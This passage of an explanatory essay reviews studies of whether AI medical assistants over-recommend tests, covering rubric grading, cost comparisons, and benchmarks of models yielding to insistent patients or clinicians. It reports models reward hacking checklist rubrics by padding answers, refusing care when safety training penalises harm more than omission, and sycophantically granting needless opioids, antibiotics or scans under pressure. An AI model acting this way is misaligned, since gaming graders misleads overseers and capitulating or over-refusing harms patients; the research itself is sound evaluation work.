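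The missing results matter little for finding overtesting, because overtested patients have test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that when doctors tested patients whose risk was low according to the model, the tests seldom led to useful treatment. To find undertesting, they followed untested patients with high predicted risk. These patients had heart attacks and other serious events, including deaths, often enough to suggest that doctors should have tested them.

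A later heart attack is an imperfect substitute for a test result. The doctor may have had a good reason, missing from the record, not to test, and a test might not have prevented the heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared emergency shifts, since doctors test more on some shifts than on others and patients don't choose which shift they get. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die than similar patients who arrived during low-testing ones. Low-risk patients had no detectable benefit from the extra testing.

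Financial incentives can't easily explain why doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute much of this pattern to errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to obvious symptoms like chest pain. A model that imitated these doctors would both overtest and undertest, and cutting its tests across the board would worsen the undertesting. Their own model also partly reflects doctors' habits, because they counted a test as useful if the patient then got a stent or bypass, which is also a doctor's decision.

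### What graders reward

In preference training, graders, who may be people or other AI models, compare answers, and developers train the model to give the kind the graders prefer. A grader comparing two answers about a sore back can see that one is more thorough, but not the care cascade its extra scan might set off. Graders may therefore favour answers with more tests, though this is a guess.

The evidence is better for rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 with criteria written by physicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a HealthBench answer gains points for each desirable criterion it meets and loses points for each undesirable one. Its score is that total divided by all the points it could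 have gained.

Suppose the physicians wrote three desirable criteria for the woman with back pain, worth 10, 5 and 5 points. An answer that meets all three scores 100%, even if it also recommends a needless MRI. If the physicians had added a five-point penalty for an early scan, that answer would score 75%. HealthBench can therefore penalise overuse only where a physician thought to write a penalty.

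Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench is for including desired content, and 22.5% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The desired content might be advice to skip a scan, so these figures don't directly measure bias toward care. But 18.6% of the weight is for safety advice, such as telling the user to see a health professional.

They also trained a small model on another set of medical checklists, which gave even more weight to including content. The model went from meeting 26% of the safety-advice criteria to meeting 60%, the largest rise in any category, and its answers nearly tripled in length. Three AI judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't.

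*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested overuse more directly by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test raised the average score by 0.3 points, less than the one-point change from a simple paraphrase. Removing the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, so a model could score higher by listing items. When the researchers grouped the criteria and added conditions that could void a whole group, adding the unwarranted test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

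These checklists came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, so the result may not apply to checklists that physicians write. It shows that a checklist can fail to discourage needless tests, but not that commercial assistants learned to order them because of such checklists.

*HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT and scoring criteria that three or more physicians write and revise. Some evaluations now also penalise long answers, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. This discourages padding but does little to discourage unnecessary tests, because a recommendation such as "get an MRI" adds only three words. Whether a rubric discourages overuse depends mostly on how often it subtracts points for needless care.

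Some newer benchmarks explicitly discourage unnecessary care. *LiveMedBench* (2026) counts it as an error to recommend an emergency visit for a minor condition that will pass. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) penalises missed referrals, needless referrals and expensive testing. *MedAction* (2026) avoids rewarding a model for matching the tests documented in each case, because that would encourage it to order them all whether or not they helped.

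### A score that counts only missed disease

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that leaving out required content is a more common and dangerous failure than stating something false. It recommends that a safety-critical omission cap the score, however good the rest of the answer is. This makes sense for a patient who needs an ambulance, but a score that counted only omissions would penalize missed disease and ignore the harms of treating healthy people (H) and of the test itself (T). Those harms are the only two terms in the numerator of the testing threshold formula, so the threshold would be zero.

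Under such a score, a test is worthwhile whenever disease is possible. Suppose a model tests 10,000 people, only one of whom is sick. With the first section's base numbers, the score would record a total gain of 90 units on average. The patients would lose about 14,900 units, because nearly 1,000 healthy people would get needless treatment and everyone would bear the harm of the test.

A small penalty only partly corrects this. If the score counted H and T at a tenth of their real size, the threshold would be about 0.17%, still roughly a tenth of what it should be. Removing the harms also lowers the upper threshold to zero, so if the model could recommend treatment without a test, its best strategy would be to treat everybody.

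The opposite mistake is to count only the harm the model's advice causes. That sets the benefit B to zero, and with the base numbers the threshold becomes 1.5. No probability can exceed 1, so by this count the model should never recommend a test.

*IatroBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety training. If developers penalise dangerous content heavily but hardly penalise omissions, a model learns that refusing is the safer choice. The paper cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of clinical errors were omissions. This is a reason not to assume that training always pushes toward more care, although the figure covers much more than missing tests and so doesn't show that the models tested too little. Few outsiders know how commercial developers weigh dangerous content against omissions.

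### Advice without an examination

Even a perfectly trained assistant might recommend more tests than a doctor, because it usually can't examine the patient. Suppose 1,000 people have the same symptoms and 20 of them have a serious disease. A doctor who examines all 1,000 finds nothing abnormal in 900, five of whom have the disease, and something abnormal in the other 100, 15 of whom have it.

A doctor who examines all 1,000 people would test only the 100 with abnormal findings, because the other 900 have a 0.6% chance of disease, below the 1.6% threshold. An assistant given only the symptoms would estimate a 2% chance for each person and recommend testing all 1,000. With the base numbers, the doctor's approach gains 1,215 units and the assistant's gains 320. The assistant's advice is better than doing nothing, but recommending an examination first would usually be better.

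A doctor can also wait a few weeks and scan only the patients whose backs are still sore. A chatbot can suggest waiting, but it may be unable to arrange a second visit or detect that the patient never came back. If developers grade each conversation separately, they may never see that waiting worked. How much this contributes to overuse is unknown.

Missing information is probably not the whole explanation. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to physicians and five language models, so the physicians couldn't examine anyone either. Most of the models still recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The study treated physicians' majority votes as the correct answers, which may have favoured the physicians. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that preference training could be one cause, but did not test this.

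## Testing an assistant on written cases

The simplest way to test whether an assistant recommends too much care is to give it written patient cases and check its advice. Two studies from October 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, AI models proposed care that cost three times as much as the doctors' plans. In the other, AI models recommended unnecessary care only about one time in twenty.

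### Three times the doctors' bill

For a study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues collected notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits. Each AI system read the patient's presenting information and wrote its own plan. Other language models then picked out the orders in the AI's plan and the treating physician's plan, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates. They tested 24 systems, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The figures below are for the 20 general-purpose systems and come from TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The referral row is the total minus tests.

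| Average cost per visit | Physicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

The models' average costs ranged from $209 a visit, more than twice the physicians' figure, to $599. Costs were no lower for systems built for medicine than for general chatbots.

The physicians ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). Depending on the model, the AI added tests in 60 to 105 of those visits (45% to 79%). The most common addition was a standard set of blood tests: a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks of blood sugar, thyroid function and cholesterol. At recent Medicare rates, the set costs roughly $60. Adding it to all 133 visits would raise a model's average testing cost per visit by about $40, well short of the $105 difference. More expensive tests, probably scans, must therefore account for much of the difference.

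The blood tests could still do harm. The metabolic panel, which the doctor saw no reason to order, reports 14 values by itself, so many healthy patients would have at least one abnormal result by chance.

A model that simply copied these physicians would order no tests in about two-thirds of visits, so the extra tests must have another source, such as the habits of other doctors, the way developers trained the models, or facts missing from the notes. Aran and colleagues compare the pattern to defensive medicine. The orders do look similar, but a model doesn't face lawsuits, so the comparison doesn't explain the extra tests.

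Some of the extra care was good. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. If those patients needed the care, the physicians ordered too little, and the AI looks worse in the cost comparison for correcting them.

### One needless recommendation in twenty

Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University led the other study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They turned 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations into 225 scenarios (Avi Blizovsky, 2026, *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות*, in Hebrew). Some scenarios described a patient who didn't need the test or treatment, and parallel ones added details that justified it.

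*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six commercial models recommended care in 5.4% of the cases that didn't call for it and advised against care in 0.6% of the cases that did. The rate of needless recommendations was much higher for two tests. The models recommended a needless electrocardiogram (ECG) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients and a needless thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases where a small nodule had been found by chance.

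If each of the 15 items had the same number of scenarios without an indication, these two tests account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points, and the models erred on the other 13 items less than 1% of the time. Both tests can start cascades, as neck ultrasounds did in South Korea and ECGs did in Ontario.

The average also hides large differences between models. Laban warned that the rate of unnecessary recommendations on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the chatbot. Someone choosing an assistant therefore needs the rate for that assistant, not the average of all six.

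Ariel's explanation is that the models were "stumbling primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate." A model could learn this hesitation from what doctors write or from what they order. One that learned from written debate should err mainly where experts disagree, while one that learned from orders should also err on services that doctors overuse despite clear guidelines, such as early scans for back pain. Researchers could compare each item's error rate with how often doctors provide that service needlessly, although 15 items are too few for a firm answer.

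The 0.6% figure is probably too optimistic for real consultations. When a scenario mentions leg weakness, the model doesn't have to ask about it, but a real patient might never bring it up. The study also did not test how the model responds when a patient keeps insisting on a scan it has advised against.

### Why both results could be right

A written plan gives a model many chances to add a needless service. If a model considers 20 possible services for each patient and wrongly recommends each one 5.4% of the time, 67% of its plans will contain at least one needless service, assuming the errors are independent. With 11 services the figure is 46%, and with 28 it is 79%, almost exactly the range Aran and colleagues found. The match is partly coincidence, because most of the errors behind the 5.4% came from two items. At the error rate of the other 13, a model considering 20 services would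 include a needless one in only 14% of its plans. But the studies' results would differ somewhat even if the models' judgement were identical in both.

The form of the question may also change the model's judgement. A model asked "does this patient need a thyroid scan?" must consider reasons for and against the scan. When it writes a whole plan, it can add a blood panel simply because plans usually include one. If the *Annals* questions named the service, they would have reduced both kinds of error, because the model could neither add the service without considering it nor forget it.

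The results also depend on how researchers count orders. A doctor's note usually lists what the doctor decided to do, while a chatbot's plan often includes suggestions such as "consider a thyroid test if the tiredness continues." If the model extracting the orders counts that suggestion as one, the plan's price includes a test the patient might never have.

Aran and colleagues used what physicians ordered as the reference standard, while Ariel and Laban used published advice. If physicians often test too little, the first method overstates the AI's overuse. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans contained useful additions, which gives a rough idea of how much. If the extra cost of those plans was average and all of it was needed, excluding it would cut the $217 gap by about $43. The AI plans would still cost about 2.8 times as much as the physicians'. The reduction would be larger if the useful additions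 were unusually expensive, or if the physicians also missed care that no guideline mentions.

The notes come from MTSamples, a public collection that has been online for many years, so some of the physicians' plans may predate current guidelines. A test that doctors rarely ordered when a note was written could be standard now. Other excess orders may be reasonable responses to an incomplete note. For example, a physician may have ordered no blood tests because the patient had them last month, without mentioning this in the note. The physician also met the patient, and may have planned to see her again in two weeks.

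The *Annals* result could understate how often the models make mistakes in everyday advice, because it depends on which items were tested. If five of the items had been as difficult as the thyroid and ECG ones, and the other ten as easy as the rest, the overall error rate would have been about 12%. The Choosing Wisely lists have also been public since 2012, and the models were almost certainly trained on them and on many articles that repeat them. Everyday advice can involve less well-known mistakes, such as ordering a needless blood panel for a man with a sore shoulder.

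The published designs can confirm some of this. Aran and colleagues measured where the extra tests fell, so their study shows that the models added many of them to visits where doctors had ordered none, but it can't show how much of the extra care was waste. The paired scenarios in *Annals* show that the models respond to a stated reason for care, because that reason is what the researchers added. But the two studies differ in their cases and their reference standard, and probably in the form of the question, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. The open plan and the choice of items seem most likely to be the main causes, because the most common extra order in *NEJM AI* was a routine panel that no one had asked about.

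### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by changing these features separately on the same patients. They could first have each model write an open plan from each of the 200 notes. Then they would ask the same model, in a fresh conversation for each service in its plan, whether the patient should have it. They would also ask about the services the physician ordered and some that neither the model nor the physician had listed.

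The experiment also needs doctors who have never met the patients to read the same notes, write plans and answer the same questions. A separate panel of clinicians would judge every order without knowing whether a doctor or a model had proposed it. For some notes, the researchers would add missing facts, such as recent test results or a planned return visit.

| Possible cause of the excess | What the researchers would see if it matters |
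|---|---|
| Open plans invite extra orders | The model advises against many services from its own plan when asked about them individually |
| Physicians' orders are a poor standard | The panel approves many of the AI's additions |
| The notes leave out important facts | Doctors who read only the notes also order more, and adding the facts reduces everyone's orders |
| The *Annals* items were easy | The model makes more errors on services drawn at random from ordinary plans than on the 15 items |

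Several of these could be true at once, and one could depend on another. For example, missing test results might matter only when a model writes an open plan. The researchers would therefore need to try each form of the question on both the original and the completed notes.

The result would help show how to reduce needless testing. Suppose a model includes an unnecessary blood panel in 60 of 100 plans but, when asked directly, recommends it for only ten of those 60 patients. Its deployer could remove most of these panels by making the model review each order before showing the plan. If the model still recommends the panel for 55 of the 60, a review won't help much, and the developer has to change what the model has learned. The researchers would also have to run the same check on panels that patients need, because a question such as "is this really necessary?" could lead the model to withdraw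 good orders.

### Telling the model to save money

Aran and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to be cost-conscious or extremely unwilling to spend money. The models' plans became cheaper but still cost more than the physicians'. So part of the excess depends on the prompt, which the deployer usually writes.

A thrifty prompt could look better in the cost comparison and still leave patients worse off. With the base numbers from the first section, testing a patient who has a 1% chance of disease does 0.59 units of harm on average, while testing one with a 3% chance does 1.23 units of good. Removing equal numbers of both tests would therefore do more harm than good. To rule this out, researchers could check how many of the useful additions that physicians had left out remain in the thrifty plans.

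Price is also a poor guide to which orders to cut. The five common blood tests are cheap, so a model told to save money might keep them and drop a single expensive scan that the patient needed. An instruction to recommend a test only if its result could change the treatment would better match the purpose of the testing threshold, and researchers could compare it with the cost-saving prompts on both kinds of error.

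### The same patient in a different tone

Whether an assistant recommends unnecessary care can also depend on how the patient writes. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. They tested the effect of the patient's writing by rewriting their cases, which were questions from an online medical forum, summaries of cancer patients, and short clinical cases from exams and other tests. For the forum and cancer cases, they had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write one version that sounded emotional and colloquial and another that sounded anxious and unsure. They also changed or removed the patient's gender in many cases. This gave 6,232 scenarios in all.

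Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, rated 2,454 of the scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. For each scenario, physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, scan or referral. The majority vote of three physicians on the original version counted as the correct answer.

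On the original cases, GPT-4o gave the majority's answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians themselves (90.5%). The physicians had an advantage here if, as it appears, their own three votes determined the majority. If so, they also split two to one on more than a quarter of the questions, since each split puts one physician in three on the losing side and their average error was 9.5%. In some of the cases where a model recommended "unnecessary" care, one of the three doctors probably did too.

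The emotional rewrites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller Chinese model, by about 16. Because a rewrite could accidentally change the medical meaning, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy across all the rewrites, in percentage points.

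| | All three questions | Tests, scans and referrals only |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 |

The physicians were almost bound to do well in this comparison, because the researchers had removed every case where the physicians' majority answer changed. The differences among the models are more informative. MedGemma, a Google model for medicine, gave the most consistent advice but was the least accurate on the original cases.

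Lower accuracy can also mean too little care. The rewrites often increased unnecessary recommendations, but after some of them Qwen2.5-32B more often told patients to stay at home when they needed help. An assistant could therefore fail to send a frightened patient for a necessary scan, even if it sends others for scans they don't need.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how much today's assistants overtest. The method would work equally well on newer models, preferably with real patients' messages instead of GPT-4o's imitations. The method would also show whether two people with the same back pain get different advice because one writes more dramatically.

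### Cases where models leave care out

NOHARM, the benchmark from the previous section in which omissions made up 76.6% of clinical errors, uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, each case has a list of possible tests, drugs, advice and follow-up. Twenty-nine physicians rated whether each action would help or harm the patient. The models made severe errors in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

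The benchmark's completeness score, given for recommending all the highly appropriate actions, ranged from 28.2% to 67.1%. Its score for avoiding harm ranged from 46.1% to 69.5%. So models that added a lot of care to ordinary visits in another study omitted much of the important care on this benchmark.

The same model could make mostly omissions in one set of cases and mostly overuse errors in another, partly because the patients differ. Suppose a model gets 10% of its decisions wrong, whether or not the patient needs care. If 75 of every 100 decisions call for action, three-quarters of its errors will be omissions, and if only 25 do, three-quarters will be overuse errors. Patients in specialist consultations are more likely to need something done than patients at routine visits, so the share of errors that are omissions can't show by itself whether a model tends to do too much or too little.

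A model could add a needless blood panel to most of its plans and hardly change its count of severe errors, because such a panel usually does little harm, whereas leaving out an urgent treatment can kill someone. NOHARM also scores restraint, or avoiding care of doubtful value, which is closer to the excess that Aran and colleagues measured. Someone testing an assistant should look at severe errors, restraint and completeness together, because a model can improve its completeness by recommending nearly everything on the list.

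### Cases that put a price on every test

Some benchmarks give the model a short description of the patient and let it order tests one at a time, with a price for each. Microsoft used this method in 2025, with cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 56 complex cases, its diagnostic tool reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians (Physicians Practice, 2026). It also spent less on tests than the physicians did, $2,396 per case compared with $2,963, and about a fifth as much per correct diagnosis.

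The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which is a serious handicap with rare diseases. The tool also had special instructions for managing tests and their cost. In Microsoft's own results, OpenAI's o3 without those instructions was about as accurate as the tool, but its workups cost more than three times as much as the tool's and well over twice as much as the physicians'. This is consistent with the high cost of AI plans in *NEJM AI* and suggests that better instructions can reduce the cost without making diagnosis worse.

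Training can also help. *MedAction* trained a 27-billion-parameter model to choose tests step by step and compared it with the same model before this training and with o3-mini on 100 difficult cases.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Test cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | $841 | $1,827 |
| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 | $1,875 |
| After training | 70% | $1,011 | $1,444 |

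The trained model spent 20% more per case than the untrained one because it investigated for longer. But its first round of tests cost less ($264, compared with $352), so it seems to have learned to start with cheaper tests and order more when needed.

The cases in these benchmarks are all patients with a disease. They can show that a model reaches the diagnosis with fewer or cheaper tests, but not whether it would avoid unnecessary tests and treatment for a healthy person. Doctors see many people whose symptoms will go away without a diagnosis, and the best plan for them may be no tests. A fairer benchmark would include such people without identifying them to the model, and would subtract the harm of any treatment they received from the model's score.

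### Acting as patients, and asking about screening

Researchers can also have someone play the patient in a conversation with the assistant. In 2025, Si and colleagues ran 384 such consultations with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. It diagnosed 77.3% of the cases correctly and prescribed a correct drug in 94.3%, but it recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% and unnecessary drugs in 57.8%. Older and wealthier patients got more intensive care. ERNIE Bot could have learned from existing practice to treat wealthier patients differently, but the researchers couldn't trace the cause. The high rate of unnecessary tests fits the idea that models recommend more when they can choose from every possible service.

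Correct answers are clearer in preventive care, where the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends some screening tests and advises against others. Comparing a model's answers with the panel's recommendations can reveal both overuse and underuse errors. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, tested 35 models on all 142 of the recommendations. Agreement with the panel varied and was much higher in newer models and with certain prompts.

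Most of the disagreement came from models avoiding a definite answer. "Discuss screening with your doctor" is fair advice when the choice depends on the patient's values. But if the panel advises against the test, the same advice leads the patient to an appointment where she may get it. Graders therefore need a separate category for vague answers, in addition to "for screening" and "against screening".

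### A checklist for a sound test

Someone who wants to test an assistant can combine the best parts of these studies:

- Write each case in two versions that differ only in whether the patient has a good reason for the test or treatment. The assistant should recommend it in one and advise against it in the other.
- Ask for an open plan and, in a separate conversation, ask about each service by name. Record conditional suggestions separately from firm orders.
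- Report overuse and underuse errors separately, each as a share of the cases in which that error was possible. Count severe harm separately from minor waste.
- Use a guideline as the reference standard where it clearly applies to the patient. Elsewhere, have a panel judge the recommendations without knowing who made them.
- Give the same text to doctors who have never met the patient, so that they and the assistant have the same information.
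- Choose services from the ones that assistants and doctors commonly order, including routine blood tests. A list of famous examples of overuse is too easy.
- Include people who need nothing done, and vary how patients describe the same symptoms.
- Use many different cases and run each more than once. Even if an assistant misses nothing in 100 cases that call for care, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Repeating those 100 cases shows whether the answers are consistent, but can't replace new patients.
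- Test the current model with the deployer's actual instructions, and test it again whenever either changes.

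## Testing an assistant against patients who insist

Patients often ask for a particular test or drug, and some keep asking after the doctor says no. An assistant that gives good advice about a written case may still give in to a patient who insists over a long conversation. The *Annals* study did not test this. Doctors give in too, so their behaviour is a useful baseline.

### What doctors do when a patient asks

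For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors to 152 primary care doctors for 298 unannounced visits. Half the actors described major depression, for which antidepressants often help. The others described adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event, for which the drugs' benefit is doubtful. In each group, about a third asked for the drug Paxil by name, a third asked whether a medicine might help, and a third asked for nothing. The table gives the share who received an antidepressant.

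| Request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% | 21 points |
| Any medicine | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Paxil | 53% | 55% | −2 points |

Both kinds of request led to more prescribing. After the general request, doctors still prescribed far more often to the actors who needed the drug than to those who didn't, but after the request for Paxil they prescribed to both groups about equally often. The general request also reduced underuse. Among actors portraying major depression, 98% of those who made it were offered at least minimally acceptable care, compared with 56% of those who asked for nothing. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) reports that the general request also made doctors more likely to ask about suicide.

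*Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns* (Epstein, Shields and colleagues, 2007) scored recordings of these visits for how well the doctor explored and acknowledged the patient's concerns. In the lowest-scoring third, 58% of the actors playing depressed patients and 48% of the others got the drug when they asked for it. In the remaining visits, the figures were 60% and 31%. Doctors who listened more seem to have turned down more of the doubtful requests without denying the drug more often to those who needed it. The groups were small, though, and doctors who listen well may also be better at diagnosis.

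Some of the pressure doctors feel exists only in their minds. In 1999, Mangione-Smith and colleagues reported that paediatricians prescribed antibiotics for apparently viral illness 62% of the time when they thought the parent wanted them, and 7% when they did not. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* adds that patients influence treatment more often by how they describe a problem than by making outright requests.

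Requests for scans succeed less often. When actors asked trainee doctors at two Californian clinics for scans they didn't need, the doctors ordered a spinal MRI in 27% of back pain visits and a brain scan in 9% of headache visits. Doctors who order such scans usually know they are unnecessary. The University of Michigan's *Why Doctors Order Scans for Lower Back Pain* describes a survey in which only 3% of clinicians thought a scan would help a patient with uncomplicated back pain, but many worried about lawsuits or lacked time to explain. An assistant has time to explain, but that may not be enough. UC Davis Health's *The value of a negative result* (2024) describes a trial in which better communication strategies did not reduce unnecessary back scans.

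### Ten rounds with a patient who won't take no

In October 2025, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, had 19 AI models play a doctor in a text consultation. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played a patient who wanted something that Choosing Wisely advises against:

- opioids for back pain, three days after a lifting injury and without red flags
- antibiotics for eight days of sinus symptoms, when the guideline says to wait ten days unless the illness is severe or getting worse again
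- a CT scan for two days of migraine-like headache

The patient used one of five tactics: fear, stories about friends and other doctors, attacks on the doctor's judgement, confident claims that the request was standard care, or references to supposed studies. It was told never to accept a refusal, and every conversation ran for ten exchanges. Five runs of each combination gave 75 conversations per model and 1,425 in all. Three AI judges then voted on whether the doctor had agreed to the request. On a sample of 95 conversations, their verdicts almost always matched those of two physicians.

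| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 19 models | 27.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% | 36.4% |

GPT-5 has a serious weakness with scans that its overall score doesn't show. Newer models weren't consistently firmer. All the tactics had similar success rates, from 35.1% to 39.3%, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so smaller ones may exist.

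Peng and colleagues had put the relevant guideline in the doctor model's instructions, so the models that gave in already had the right answer. More medical knowledge would probably not have helped them. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with five other models. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models abandoned it 7.8% of the time, and 6.3% of the time even when their instructions included the verified answer.

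However, *SycoEval-EM* did not give the model strict instructions. It instructed the model to "consider" guidelines and to balance the patient's satisfaction and anxiety against sound medical advice, which could leave room for compromise. A deployer's wording could make its assistant more or less likely to give in.

The success rates also depend on how long the conversation lasts. If 44% of patients succeed within ten exchanges with a model, and the chance is the same at each exchange, that chance is about 5.6%. A patient who asked twice and then stopped would succeed only 11% of the time. The actors who visited the trainee doctors accepted a firm refusal, so their 9% success rate for brain scans can't be compared directly with the 44% for the models.

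A larger problem is that every request in the experiment was for care the patient should not have, so a model that refused everything would get the same perfect score as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why scans were easier to get than opioids

Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist opioid requests because addiction and overdose are vivid, immediate harms, while the harms of a needless scan are delayed and spread out. This is plausible, but the scenarios differ in other ways. Developers may have trained models to be especially wary of opioids. The headache guideline also assumes a normal neurological examination, which an assistant can't do by text, so a model has more reason to be unsure about the scan. Appeals to fear succeeded in 50.5% of CT requests but only 22.1% of opioid requests, perhaps because a scan, unlike an opioid, can address a fear of brain tumours.

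Researchers could test this idea by keeping the headache and the request the same and changing only the harm described in the guideline. One version would mention a small risk of cancer decades later, and the other would mention a risk of an immediate allergic reaction, with equal expected harm. If the idea is right, models should refuse more often in the second version.

### Newer models, and patients who resist care

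Some newer models seem better at resisting pressure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a 2026 preprint, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on 200 invented cases. The models abandoned a correct recommendation under pressure in only 7.1% of responses. The cases and the pressure differed from those in *SycoEval-EM*, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

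*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, but on diagnoses rather than orders. A simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding new symptoms. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient insisted on an invented disease, the rates were 0% and 2.8%.

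But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, often to something neither side had proposed at first. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time when a patient disagreed without naming a disease. An assistant might likewise refuse an MRI but offer a CT scan or a referral to end the argument. A tester should therefore count every order added under pressure, including those the patient never asked for.

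Patients also press for too little care. In a third of the 600 conversations in Joy and Farhan's *MedPRESS* (2026), the patient plays down worrying symptoms or resists urgent care. The 20 models tested, many of them small or old, gave in more often to these patients than to patients demanding drugs. Over the whole benchmark, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of first replies to 75.7% of fifth replies. Telling the models to resist such pressure lowered the average rate of unsafe agreement across all five replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

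Using both benchmarks would catch an assistant that always refuses care or always recommends it. But an assistant that contradicted every patient could pass both, so a sound test also needs patients who are right about the care they need.

### When the person pressing is the doctor

Ping and colleagues found that models were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user challenging it claimed to be a physician. The odds were 2.62 times as high as for a layperson. Some deference to doctors is reasonable, because a doctor who has examined the patient may know something the assistant doesn't.

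Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affects AI models when the clinician has no extra information. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations and asked for a diagnosis and next steps. They then repeated each case with a clinician's opinion added and an instruction to analyse the case independently. The share of responses that included at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

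That helped when the opinion came from an expert. The researchers also replaced the expert's next steps with mistakes an inexperienced doctor might make, such as ordering a needless invasive test or delaying treatment. Clinicians rated how much harm each mistake could do, and the researchers ran every case 20 times.

| Possible harm | Mistakes repeated in at least one run | Mistakes repeated in more than half |
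|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the risk in a single consultation, because each model had 20 chances to repeat a mistake. The second suggests a remedy, which is to run a case several times and keep only the steps that appear in most runs. This would also remove about a fifth of the helpful steps. Doctors could instead tell the assistant when they are unsure, which requires no repeated runs. In three models, prompts that signalled uncertainty or inexperience greatly reduced the mistakes repeated in most runs and preserved the benefit of expert advice. But the prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from occasionally repeating the most dangerous mistakes.

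Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute the models' diagnoses. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

| Model | Accepted the right answer | Accepted the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3 points |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 points |
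| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20 points |

Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Both changes would look like improvements on a test that measured only resistance. The smaller difference doesn't prove that GPT-5's judgement got worse, because the cases it still got wrong were probably harder.

### Respecting a wish or giving in

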